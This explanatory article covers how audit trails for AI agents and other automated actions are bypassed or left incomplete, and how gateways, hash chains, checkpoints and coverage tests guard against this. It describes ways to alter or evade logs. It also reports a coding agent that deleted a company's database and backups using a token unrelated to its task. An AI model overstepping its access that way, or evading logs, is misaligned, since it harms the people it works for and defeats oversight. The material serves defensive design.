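# Audit trails for automated actions: how they are bypassed or left incomplete, and how to design against it

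## What an audit trail records and what it can prove

An audit trail, or audit log, is a time-ordered record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone can later establish who did what, and with what result. Accountants use the term for the documents behind the totals in a ledger, and hospitals and stock exchanges also keep audit trails. For automated systems, the most important entries record consequential actions, which are those that affect things outside the system that takes them, such as a payment, a deletion, a sent message or a change of permissions. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging from December 2027 at the earliest (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

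NIST's *audit trail* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks for a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" around an operation. NIST's *audit log* entry includes another sense, a record that provides documentary evidence of specific events. Reconstruction and evidence are different demands. An engineer who hunts a bug wants to reconstruct a run and has little reason to suspect the log. A customer who disputes a payment has plenty. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, locate the trouble in who holds the pen: in conventional logging one party writes, stores and displays the record of its own conduct. That is good enough for debugging, they argue, and not for a dispute. (Both work at Aurite AI, a firm that builds a logging and control system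 for agents, so they have an interest in the conclusion. It holds up anyway.)

### One refund and its four records

In a hypothetical online shop, an AI agent answers customers and issues refunds. A customer returns a pair of €90 headphones, and the agent mistakenly adds a zero and refunds €900.

The agent is a language model that picks actions, together with the software that carries them out, called the harness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. The model returns text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness parses the text, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and then the model produces the next step. In this shop the model can reach the bank only through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to write the record of the run.

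At 10:02 the customer's message arrives, and the harness saves it. The model responds with a call to the refund tool for €900 on order 1182. The harness saves the call and sends it to the gateway, a component outside the agent that actions must pass through and that can check, refuse and record them. The gateway checks that the amount is below the shop's limit of €1,000, writes its own entry and forwards the request to the bank. The bank moves the money, enters the payment in its books and returns a reference number through the gateway to the harness. The shop's log store then combines the lines from the harness and the gateway into one stored entry: 10:02, refund agent, order 1182, €900, paid, bank reference.

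| Record of the refund | Who or what writes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | The harness | The team that runs the agent |
| Gateway entry | The gateway | The shop's payments team |
| Stored log entry | The log store, from the two records above | The log's administrators |
| Payment in the bank's books | The bank | The bank's staff, and nobody at the shop |

An administrator is anyone with the privileges to configure, stop, edit or delete the log or the system that writes it. In a small shop, one person may hold those privileges over the harness, the gateway and the log store. The bank's books are an independent record, meaning an account of the same action kept by a party that neither the agent nor the shop controls.

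How much independence a record needs depends on the dispute. Zhao discusses a similar case in which an agent sends emails, and treats the firm's mail gateway as an independent writer because a different team runs it. That is fair when the question is whether the agent's own team kept an honest log. But when the shop and a customer disagree, the gateway team works for one of the two sides, so the bank's books are the only independent record left.

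The shop may also invite a monitor, an outside party that checks the log for wrong or unexpected entries. An external accountant who reviews the refunds each week would ask why a €90 order produced a €900 payment. To answer, someone has to match the four records, and the bank's reference number makes that easy. Matching is much harder without a common identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had the attack traffic and OpenAI had the logs that identified the responsible run, but nothing in the traffic linked it to those logs, and the connection emerged only through separate investigations.

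Audit trails matter more for agents because agents act fast, often under borrowed accounts, and their harness usually writes the only record of the run. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, using an access token from a file unrelated to the agent's task. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) reports that staff then pieced bookings together from payment logs, calendar entries and confirmation emails. The agent wrote a confession when asked, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, but an explanation that a model generates afterwards is no substitute for a record made at the time. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that when an agent uses a person's credential, every downstream log shows that person. *Authorization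 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all sixteen the harness was the only writer of the record.

### Four ways the trail can fail

Suppose the €900 has left the shop's account. The trail can fail the person who later looks for it in four ways.

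The action may have gone unrecorded. An employee may have issued the refund on the bank's own website, which bypasses the gateway, or the harness may have crashed after the payment but before writing the record. Records can also be incomplete without any bad intent. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. The harness had rejected the replies containing those calls, for instance because a reply held several calls at once, and had saved neither the replies nor the rejections.

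The agent requested €900, but the harness logged €90, either because of a bug or because someone had changed its code. The record was wrong when it was written, so there is no later edit to find.

Someone can alter a record after it is written. For example, an administrator might change a stored entry from €900 to €90. Deleting an entry is also a form of alteration, although the result looks the same as if nobody had ever written it.

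In a split view, different readers see different records. The shop's finance team opens a log that shows €900, while the external accountant receives a copy that shows €90. Each copy may be internally consistent.

| Failure | Protection | What the protection leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the action | A gateway that every refund must pass and that records it; regular comparison with the bank's statement | Actions that pass neither the gateway nor any other independent writer |
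| The record was false from the start | Entry-by-entry comparison with an independent record | Errors that reached both writers from the same source |
| Someone altered the record afterwards | A hash chain whose latest fingerprint an outsider holds | Entries newer than the outsider's copy; the original text, which a fingerprint cannot restore |
| Different readers see different records | Signed checkpoints that readers compare, or that outside witnesses sign | Readers who never compare, and witnesses who collude with the operator |

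### Integrity and completeness

Most products sold as secure audit logs protect integrity, which means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the log's entries since they were recorded. Completeness, a different property, means that the log contains every event that should be in it.

A log can have integrity without being complete, and vice versa. Suppose the shop issued four refunds. If the log holds only three entries, all unaltered, it has integrity but is incomplete. If it holds all four but an administrator later edited an amount, it is complete but lacks integrity. In Zhao's example of the first case, an agent's log passes verification, including the signature check, but lists three emails when the mail gateway delivered four.

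Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. The auditing standard ISA 315, as set out by the accountancy body ACCA, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded transactions happened) from completeness (all transactions that should have been recorded have been). An auditor tests occurrence by starting from the ledger and looking for the event. Testing completeness requires starting from another source, such as the bank statement, and looking for the ledger entry, because the ledger won't show a refund that was never recorded.

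Integrity checks also don't show that a record is true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false entries during its runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28, which was correct, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

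Some designers state this limit openly. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a logging system for agents that use tools, lists completeness as a non-goal. The system guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it but leaves others to ensure that all events reach it. A supplier who promises a "tamper-proof" log and lets the buyer assume it is complete is misleading the buyer. Zhao proves, under a stated model, that sealing an agent's own entries can never rule out an omitted action.

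The completeness of an audit trail also depends on what each entry contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates the share of relevant actions that appear in the record from the share of necessary fields that are preserved for each action. An entry that reads "refund issued, order 1182" counts toward the first measure, but without the amount it can't show whether the refund was missing a zero.

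### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Anyone can compute a hash, so a fingerprint alone doesn't show who made it.

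To sign data digitally, the signer computes a signature over it with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. A valid signature doesn't prove that the data is true. If a harness pays out €900 and signs a record of "€90", the signature is still valid.

In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, uses the usual construction. Each row stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which is a SHA-256 hash of the previous hash, the sequence number and the row's content. To verify the log, a program recomputes the hashes from the start and reports the first break, which may be a gap in the numbering, a wrong reference to the previous row,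 or a row that no longer matches its own hash.

In a toy example, each entry's fingerprint is the remainder after dividing a sum by 997. The sum is 31 times the previous fingerprint, plus 7 times the entry number, plus the amount in euros. The starting fingerprint is 0, and the chain holds three refunds, of €40, €900 and €25.

- Entry 1: 31 × 0 + 7 + 40 = 47, so the fingerprint is 47.
- Entry 2: 31 × 47 + 14 + 900 = 2,371, remainder 377.
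- Entry 3: 31 × 377 + 21 + 25 = 11,733, remainder 766.

An administrator now changes only the middle refund, to €90. The accountant recomputes entry 2 and gets 31 × 47 + 14 + 90 = 1,561, remainder 564. The log still has 377 there, so the chain breaks at entry 2. If the administrator replaces the 377 with 564, the break only moves to entry 3, which still lists 377 as the previous fingerprint.

The administrator can also recompute entry 3: 31 × 564 + 21 + 25 = 17,530, which leaves a remainder of 581.

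| Entry | Original log | Amount changed, nothing recomputed | Every later fingerprint recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40, fingerprint 47 | €40, fingerprint 47 | €40, fingerprint 47 |
| 2 | €900, fingerprint 377 | €90, fingerprint 377 (should be 564) | €90, fingerprint 564 |
| 3 | €25, fingerprint 766 | €25, fingerprint 766 | €25, fingerprint 581 |
| Result of the check | Verifies | Breaks at entry 2 | Verifies |

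The log in the last column is flawless. Its final fingerprint is 581 where it used to be 766, and that difference matters only if somebody outside the shop wrote down 766 before the edit. (The toy function is also far too weak for real use: a refund of €1,897 would give entry 2 the same fingerprint as €900. SHA-256 closes that hole. It does nothing about recomputation, which takes a computer moments even for a long log.)

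Signatures protect a log only while the forger lacks the signing key. Nian and colleagues grade log integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures. The top level lets a third party verify entries without relying on the original system, but the operator often controls the signing service too. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an operator with access to both their ledger's database and its signing service could rewrite history and sign it again, and that only someone who holds an earlier export could show this had happened. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any append-only log that its operator runs alone. In the example, the accountant's slip of paper with 766 on it would expose the administrator's rewrite. *aiAuthZ* lets operators fetch the current final hash for this purpose and place it in outside append-only storage.

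### Merkle trees

Checking one refund against the accountant's 766 requires working through the chain, which is slow when the log holds a million entries. A Merkle tree shortens the check. For four refunds, the log computes a fingerprint for each entry, then one for each of the two pairs of fingerprints, then one for the two results. This last fingerprint, at the top of the tree, depends on all four entries.

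To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the shop gives the accountant that entry, the fingerprint of entry 1 and the joint fingerprint of entries 3 and 4. The accountant combines them in order and compares the result with the top value. This takes two fingerprints for a log of four entries and about twenty for a log of a million. The accountant does not have to read the other customers' refunds.

Operators of such logs usually publish checkpoints at intervals. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's size and top fingerprint at one moment. It serves the same purpose as the 766 in the chain. Many outsiders can keep a copy because it is small, and a similarly short consistency proof can show them whether a later checkpoint extends the one they hold.

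## Making the logged path the only path to a consequential action

Checkpoints can protect only entries that exist. The log records only the actions that pass through the control point feeding it, so before choosing a hash chain, the shop has to find out which refunds can reach the bank without passing that point.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Security engineers trace the idea of an unavoidable control point to the reference monitor, described in Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks attempts by users or programs to access files, devices or other programs. It must check every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

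Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included a similar rule among the design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They called it complete mediation, and it requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, which means that a system denies access unless a rule permits it. If the refund shop permits only the gateway, a route that somebody forgot stays closed, whereas it would stay open if the shop only forbade a list of routes.

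Both principles concern permission, but they also determine how good the log can be. A component that must approve every refund can record every refund, while one that only receives reports will miss any refund that nobody reports. The other requirements matter too, because an engineer who can alter the gateway can make it write false entries, and no auditor will read all the code in a million-line gateway.

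*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies complete mediation to agents by checking each tool call when it happens, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. The paper's reason is that several parties may contribute to one action. In the shop, the customer asked for money back, the model picked €900, the gateway held the key and the bank paid. A check at the start of the session could not have caught the extra zero, because nobody had named an amount yet.

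### A refund through the gateway, step by step

The gateway let the €900 through because it compared the amount only with the shop's limit of €1,000.

1. The gateway holds the only key to the bank's refund interface. The harness holds a different key, which lets it send requests to the gateway and do nothing else. The shop also asks the bank to accept refund requests only from the gateway's network address.
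2. The harness sends the order number, the amount, the agent's identity and the number of the customer's conversation. The gateway gives the request a reference, R-5071.
3. The gateway looks up order 1182, finds that the headphones cost €90 and refuses to refund €900. The agent corrects the amount, and the new request gets the reference R-5072 and passes.
4. Before contacting the bank, the gateway writes its intent to the log: R-5072, refund agent, order 1182, €90, approved under version 14 of the rules. It waits until the log store confirms that it has saved the entry. (Whether to pay when no confirmation comes is a separate decision, with costs either way.)
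5. The gateway sends the refund to the bank, with R-5072 in the reference field.
6. The gateway copies the amount and the bank's own reference from the bank's reply into an outcome entry, and only then passes the result to the harness.

Google describes a similar gateway, the Tool Proxy, which runs administrative commands on behalf of engineers. The proxy logs the request and the checks, confirms that the caller belongs to the right group, and, for a sensitive command, waits for a second person to approve. It then runs the command and returns the result code and output. Engineers have to use the proxy except in emergencies, because Google changed the servers to refuse direct connections at all other times. This restriction does more than the proxy's own logging to make the record nearly complete.

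Google lists several drawbacks of a gateway. It needs maintenance, its rules may contain errors, and everything stops when it fails, so Google runs several copies. An attacker may also take it over. To limit the damage, Google's proxy forwards the caller's identity, so no command runs with the proxy's own privileges. The shop can't do this, because the bank identifies only the shop, not the individual caller, and the gateway has to hold the shop's key. Whoever controls the gateway can both pay refunds and write the log entries about them. A daily limit that the bank enforces on the key would at least cap the loss.

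### Why the intent comes before the payment

The simplest design writes one entry, after the bank has paid. It works until the gateway crashes at the wrong moment.

| Moment of the crash | One entry, written after the payment | Intent before, outcome after |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the payment | No payment, no entry | No payment, an intent entry |
| Just after the payment | Payment, no entry | Payment, an intent entry |
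| After the last write | Payment, one entry | Payment, both entries |

In the middle row, the simple design leaves no sign that money has left the account. If the system writes the intent first, someone can see that R-5072 has no outcome and ask the bank about it. The intent entry alone doesn't show whether the bank paid, because the first two rows look the same in the log.

This design adds a second write and a short wait before each payment. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports that its full system took a median of about 48 microseconds to structure, hash and chain an event on one Apple computer, which gives an idea of the local part of the delay. Confirmation from a log store on another machine takes longer, but the shop already has to wait for a bank when it makes a payment.

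The source of each entry matters as much as its timing. If a model adds a zero to a €90 refund by mistake, its report may well still give the amount as €90, since that was the intended amount. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore keeps separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command the software sent, and the effect that came back. In the shop, the first comes from the agent, the second from the gateway's request to the bank, and the third from the bank's reply. Any mismatch among the three is useful evidence.

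### What Copilot's audit log left out

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's documents to answer questions, shows the problem with basing a log on the assistant's answer instead of its actions. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's audit records include a field that lists all the files, emails and other resources Copilot accessed for a request, with the type of access, whether it succeeded and any policy that blocked it.

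On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, was testing a product that relied on these records and noticed that they were unreliable. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving any trace of the file in the log when its answer contained no link to the file. Korman calls the log empty in such cases, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a record without the file's name. Under the last two accounts, a security team could see that an employee had used Copilot but not what Copilot had read.

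Korman gives no technical cause, but the symptoms suggest that the software compiled the list of files from the links in the finished answer. If so, the fix is to log each file when the document store sends it, because Copilot can't summarise a file it never received. Copilot's reads were also logged only as Copilot interactions, not as ordinary file accesses by the user. Korman thinks this is right, since the user never opened the file. But a second entry by the document store, marked as Copilot's access on the user's behalf, would have kept the attribution accurate and revealed the reads missing from Copilot's log.

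Korman reported the fault at once. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, though his report still had the status "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish a day later. Michael Bargury, of the security firm Zenity, had described the fault long before Korman's report, at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise online. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros, which is not part of Microsoft, ran a single test with a similar request and found the files in the record.

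Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers. In the correspondence he quotes, that decision depended on whether the fault deserved a CVE, a number in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Microsoft first said there would be no CVE because the fix needed no action by customers. Its *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) had tied CVEs for cloud services to cases where customers need to act. Microsoft widened the practice in 2024 with *Toward greater transparency*, and TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes the new commitment to issue CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers have nothing to do. When Korman pointed to the newer policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the fault "important" and not "critical".

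Korman accepts that this fits the policy but objects to the policy. On audit logs he has the better argument, even though his firm sells security products. Most faults in a cloud service need no further action once they are fixed, but fixing a log doesn't repair last year's entries, and a hospital or law firm that relies on them needs to know which months it can't trust. So customers did need to act, by reassessing their records. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, notes no specific harm from the fault. This is weak evidence that there was none, because an investigator would have used the missing entries to find it.

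### Closing the other routes

A gateway records only the refunds that pass through it, even if its entries are perfect. To find the other routes, the shop should start from the bank's side and list every key, login and program that can make the bank pay. The bank can print a list of active keys, which is more reliable than the engineers' memory of what they built.

| Route | How it could bypass the shop's log | How to close it |
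|---|---|---|
| Second credentials | An old key with refund rights sits in a developer's settings file | Cancel every key except the gateway's |
| Direct database edits | Someone marks an order "refund due", and a payout program pays it | Have the payout program submit the refund to the gateway, and restrict who can edit that field |
| Older interfaces | The first version of the shop's app still contacts the bank itself | Send its requests through the gateway, or switch it off |
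| Background jobs | A nightly program refunds cancelled orders in bulk | Make it submit each refund to the gateway separately |
| Delegated agents | The refund agent passes the task to another agent with its own bank access | Give the other agent no bank key, and record both identities |
| Shared accounts | Three employees use one login to the bank's website | Give each a personal login without refund rights |

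The stray token behind the PocketOS deletion was a second credential. Shared accounts cause a different problem, because even if the bank records the refund perfectly, nobody can tell which of the three people using the account made it.

Delegation can lose the same information even without a shared login. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing authorisation software typically reduces a chain of delegation to its most recent caller. If the refund agent asks a payments agent to act, the log names only the payments agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* stores the identity of the agent that made the request, along with the fingerprint of the matching entry in that agent's own log, so a reader can follow the chain back. In Tallam's architecture, an agent that acts for another has only the permissions that everyone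 in the chain shares. If the refund agent may pay up to €200 and the payments agent up to €1,000, a refund that passes through both can't exceed €200.

The shop can't close every route. A customer who complains to a card company may get the money back through a chargeback, which the bank carries out without going through the gateway. Someone has to compare the log with the bank's statement to find these payments.

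### A coverage test

An inventory may be wrong, so the shop should test it against the system. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog, describes a good model for such a test. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers created a new agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. They carried out administrative actions that Microsoft listed as logged, waited 24 hours for slow entries and compared the log with the list. Four kinds of action were missing: changes to an agent's login requirement, changes to its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it. The gap in conversation logging changes is especially awkward because a reader of the audit log could not tell that somebody had switched off another log.

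Microsoft fixed all four by October. When Datadog repeated the test in November, two were missing again or appeared only sometimes. Microsoft replied in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. A team that tested only once, in October, would have concluded that everything worked.

The shop could run its own version in an afternoon, plus the waiting time:

1. List every route to the bank, including those that the shop believes it has closed.
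2. Set up the bank's test environment with its own credentials, so that a mistake in the test costs nothing. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Google engineers, recommend this separation for any test that changes data.
3. Attempt a refund by each route, with a different amount each time, such as €1.01, €1.02 and €1.03. The amounts make the refunds easy to match even if a route drops the reference number.
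4. Wait for the longest delay that the log's supplier states.
5. Compare the bank's test statement with the log. Each payment needs an entry with the right amount and the right identity, and a supposedly closed route should have produced no payment at all.
6. Repeat the test after every release and at fixed intervals.

One attempt per route is too few when entries go missing at random. If a route loses one entry in five, a single attempt has an 80% chance of missing the problem. With independent attempts, the chance that *n* in a row all appear in the log is 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 14 attempts. A route that loses one entry in a hundred needs about 300 attempts to reach the same threshold. At that point it makes more sense to compare the full bank statement with the full log than to keep sending test refunds. The comparison also catches routes missing from the list, which this test can't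 detect.

### Emergency access and other forced paths

A forced path is a way to carry out an action by overriding the normal gateway or going around it. Suppose the gateway blocks a legitimate refund of €1,200. The best forced path is then an override inside the gateway itself. A manager signs in under her own name and enters a reason. The gateway then skips the rule that blocked the refund, pays it, and logs her name and the reason.

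An override is useless when the gateway is down. Suppose a faulty program charges 40 customers twice on a Saturday evening, and the gateway fails under the load. The shop needs a way to return the money before Monday. If it has not prepared one, an engineer will probably improvise, most likely by keeping a private copy of the bank key for emergencies. Google has the same worry about its proxies. Engineers may resist a tool that stands between them and the servers, so Google provides a "breakglass" mechanism that lets them through in an emergency.

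In the shop, the on-call engineer asks a password vault for emergency access to the bank and cites the incident number. The finance manager has to approve the request. The vault then writes an entry to a log that does not depend on the gateway, alerts the shop's owner and the external accountant, and releases a login in the engineer's name that expires after two hours. She uses this login only for the emergency, so every payment under it on the bank's statement is an emergency payment. On Monday the accountant matches the payments to the 40 double charges, and the shop adds the payments to its main log, marked as late entries, with the bank's references.

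The vault's entry serves the same purpose as the gateway's intent entry because both are written before any money moves. An engineer who forgets or chooses not to write up her payments still can't remove the record that she had access from nine until eleven.

Google's published practice has most of these parts. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) presented the principle that every change to Google's live systems goes through automation, a safe proxy or an audited emergency route. Google estimates that this approach could have prevented or reduced the severity of about 13% of the outages it evaluated, so it had reasons beyond security to adopt it. Google has tightened the emergency route, according to a description it last updated in June 2024. Staff have no permanent membership of the powerful roles and must request temporary membership, which typically lasts less than a day,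 with a business justification and another person's approval. For sufficiently sensitive services, the justification must cite an ongoing emergency. Google monitors these grants and their use in real time, and manually reviews each grant of its most sensitive roles afterwards.

Google lets one person open a session without a second approver only when its own systems have locked everybody out, because the approval software may be part of what has failed. It generates the keys for these sessions in a separate, auditable process, stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and logs a complete transcript of each session. A small shop could keep an equivalent credential in a sealed, numbered envelope in its accountant's safe.

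Session transcripts are weaker evidence than they seem. Barrett and colleagues warn that logging the start of an open-ended session reveals little about what the person did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily defeat many tools that record such sessions. Even a full transcript may be hard to follow. Google acknowledges in its 2024 description that people can also evade monitoring that checks commands after the fact. The remedy is to make the emergency tool narrow. If a login can only refund existing orders, up to the price paid, reviewers can check a list of refunds instead of hours of commands typed by someone with full access to the payment server.

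Barrett and colleagues write that Google usually gives the review to the engineer's own team, for example at a weekly meeting about the last on-call shift. Teammates know the work and will notice if someone keeps using emergency access for something he doesn't need, but they may also be his friends. An outside auditor has more distance but may want to keep the contract. Google also uses a central team, because an intruder who moves between teams may do only one or two odd things in each. It attaches a structured reference, such as a customer's case number, to sensitive actions so that a program can check whether the data somebody viewed belonged to that customer. In the shop, an order number in each late entry would let a program confirm that all 40 payments went to people the shop had charged twice.

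Frequent emergencies suggest that the gateway lacks a function. If staff need the emergency login every Friday to make the same kind of refund, the shop should add that refund to the gateway. Otherwise reviewers get used to approving the same line each week and stop treating the alert as a sign of something unusual.

### Is the evidence ever complete by design?

Two designs from 2026 record agents' actions at a control point but differ in whether they promise complete evidence. In Tallam's architecture, a "reasoning plane" decides what an agent may do, and four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) enforce the decision. Tallam says each decision produces a complete and tamper-evident record. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes no such claim.

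They disagree less than it seems. Tallam uses "by construction" to describe authority, meaning that a compromised agent can't exceed the permissions of its delegation chain. The completeness claim is about the record of each decision. A complete record of decisions is a complete record of actions only if no action can happen without a decision. Tallam treats this as a separate property, mediation coverage, and argues for it from the structure of the system without a formal proof. The tests covered the core policy engine, whose records allowed reconstruction in every trial. Tallam leaves a trial of the full system with live agents to later work.

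When an employee pays a €900 refund on the bank's website, the reasoning plane makes no decision and so produces no record. The claim that every decision has a complete record is still true, but a buyer who reads "complete" will probably assume it covers every refund.

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports that, in tests on a log of 10,000 events, its full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history that the researchers tried. All of these attacks targeted events that had already reached the recorder. The paper calls the loss of actions that bypass the gateway a fundamental limit of audit by software. This description is useful to buyers because it shows that preventing such bypasses remains their responsibility.

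The paper also suggests, as future work, running the gateway in a protected area of a processor, which would sign a statement of exactly which program it is running. An outsider could compare the statement with a published version of the gateway's code, so the operator could no longer quietly replace the gateway with one that skips entries. The paper lists a compromised signing key and channels outside the protected area as remaining risks. The statement would show that the shop's gateway runs the right code, but it could not reveal an old bank key in a developer's settings file. To find that, the shop would still have to ask the bank for its list of active keys.

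## What happens when the log cannot be written

Suppose the shop's gateway sends a refund's intent entry to the log store and receives no confirmation. The gateway can withhold the refund (failing closed) or pay it and leave it unrecorded (failing open). In many systems, nobody has deliberately chosen between the two. The software queues each entry and continues, whether or not the entry reaches a disk.

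### How entries go missing by accident

A log entry usually waits in a fixed-size buffer in memory until a separate program writes it to disk or sends it to another machine. By default, Linux queues up to 64 audit records for its audit daemon, the background program that stores them. Grubb warns in the Linux manual page *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* that bursts of activity can exceed that limit.

A crash destroys any log records still in memory. Under the default setting in *auditd.conf(5)*, the audit daemon forces records onto the disk only at intervals and doesn't wait for the write to finish, so a power cut can lose the latest ones. Systems that send their logs to protected storage have a similar weakness. According to *HardLog*, a paper on a hardware device for audit logs, these systems send entries in batches, for example after tens of seconds, because sending each entry immediately would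 slow the machine too much.

Other losses come from settings. Engineers who track a website's speed may keep one event in a hundred, which is enough to estimate an average. If the shop sampled its refunds at that rate, the log would have a 99% chance of missing the €900 refund. Some logging is off by default. Grubb (2023), in *auditctl(8)*, explains that many Linux systems come with a rule that makes every new process skip auditing, usually to avoid a small slowdown. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, logs no audit events until an operator supplies a policy file, according to its documentation, *Auditing*. Neither system shows an error message, because the software is working as configured.

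### The arithmetic of a full buffer

Suppose 50,000 events arrive each second, the collector writes 30,000 of them, and the buffer holds 100,000. The backlog grows by 20,000 events a second, so the buffer is full after 5 seconds. From then on, the system loses 20,000 events a second, or 40% of what arrives. A buffer ten times as large only delays the losses by 45 seconds.

| Length of the burst | Events that arrive | Lost with room for 100,000 | Lost with room for 1,000,000 |
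|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 250,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 3,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 minutes | 30,000,000 | 11,900,000 | 11,000,000 |

The larger buffer saves most of the entries that would otherwise be lost in a one-minute burst, but very few in a ten-minute one. It also means a crash can lose more entries, since up to a million may be in memory when the power fails.

A buffer can hold events during a short interruption, and it should be large enough for the longest interruption expected. In an example from Kubernetes, a server handles 100 requests a second and logs each one twice. If the log's destination can take up to 5 seconds to write, the buffer needs room for 200 × 5 = 1,000 events. By default, the buffer for a remote log holds 10,000 events, and the server sends at most 4,000 events a second, in 10 batches of up to 400. If 5,000 events arrive each second, the buffer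 gains 1,000 a second and overflows after 10 seconds, ignoring a small allowance for bursts.

The shop will never issue enough refunds to fill such a buffer, but page views might. If both kinds of entry go through one collector, an overflow will drop refund entries along with page views, so refund entries need their own queue. If the overflow drops 40% of entries at random, the chance of keeping both the intent and outcome entries for refund R-5072 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

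### How much real systems lose

In *eAudit* (2024), Sekar, Kimm and Aich measured how many events several Linux audit tools lost. To know how many events each tool should have recorded, they chose simple test programs whose system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) they could count in advance. One program imitated a mail server and another repeatedly started a tiny program. They ran both at full speed on a two-core computer, then added longer and longer pauses to see when the losses stopped.

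In the mail-server test at full speed, the research system CamFlow lost about 66% of file creations and deletions, and another, ProvBPF, lost about 98%. The popular tool sysdig captured everything only when the tests ran about three times slower. Linux's audit daemon lost nothing, but it made the programs run five to eight times slower. On a newer machine with twelve cores, sysdig lost over 95% of events in the worst case, but it kept nearly everything while the machine compiled the Linux kernel, which takes a lot of computation and relatively few system calls. A supplier's loss figure is therefore of little use unless the supplier also describes the workload used to measure it.

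The researchers' own tool, eAudit, lost no records in any test, including one with about 17 million calls a second. It writes compact records and passes them to the collector in batches of 100 by default. Passing each record separately would take about 3.7 microseconds, mostly to wake the collector, while batching and less frequent wake-ups cut this to about 0.01 microseconds per record. Developers tend to choose tests that their own tool can pass, but eAudit also lost up to 60% with batching switched off, which is good evidence for the researchers' explanation. A larger main buffer helped in short tests but not in long ones, as the arithmetic predicts.

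Batching leaves records in memory for longer, so eAudit sends records of the most important calls, such as those that start a program or change a user's privileges, without waiting for the batch to fill. When the researchers stopped their tests at random moments, the older tools still had between about 52,000 and 435,000 records in memory, while eAudit typically had a few hundred. The shop can likewise batch page views while the gateway writes each refund's intent immediately.

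In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) studied systems meant to preserve logs after an attacker has taken over the operating system. They found that these systems failed to generate entries for the vast majority of attack events because their logging was inefficient.

An agent's log can lose entries at far lower speeds. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system in which a gate outside the model approves or rejects each action. A shared file, the ledger, records the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing of the case. The ledger was complete when actions ran one after another, but it lost 9.66% of records when two writers used it at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines also survived only as fragments.

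Jing's repair has three parts. A lock lets only one writer use the file at a time, each record goes out in a single write, and the writer waits until the operating system has moved the data to disk. No records were lost in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. These figures come from one Windows computer and a single-author preprint, so they won't carry over to other systems. The fault is easy to introduce by accident, because a shop that adds a second refund agent may then have two writers, and a test with one agent would not reveal the problem.

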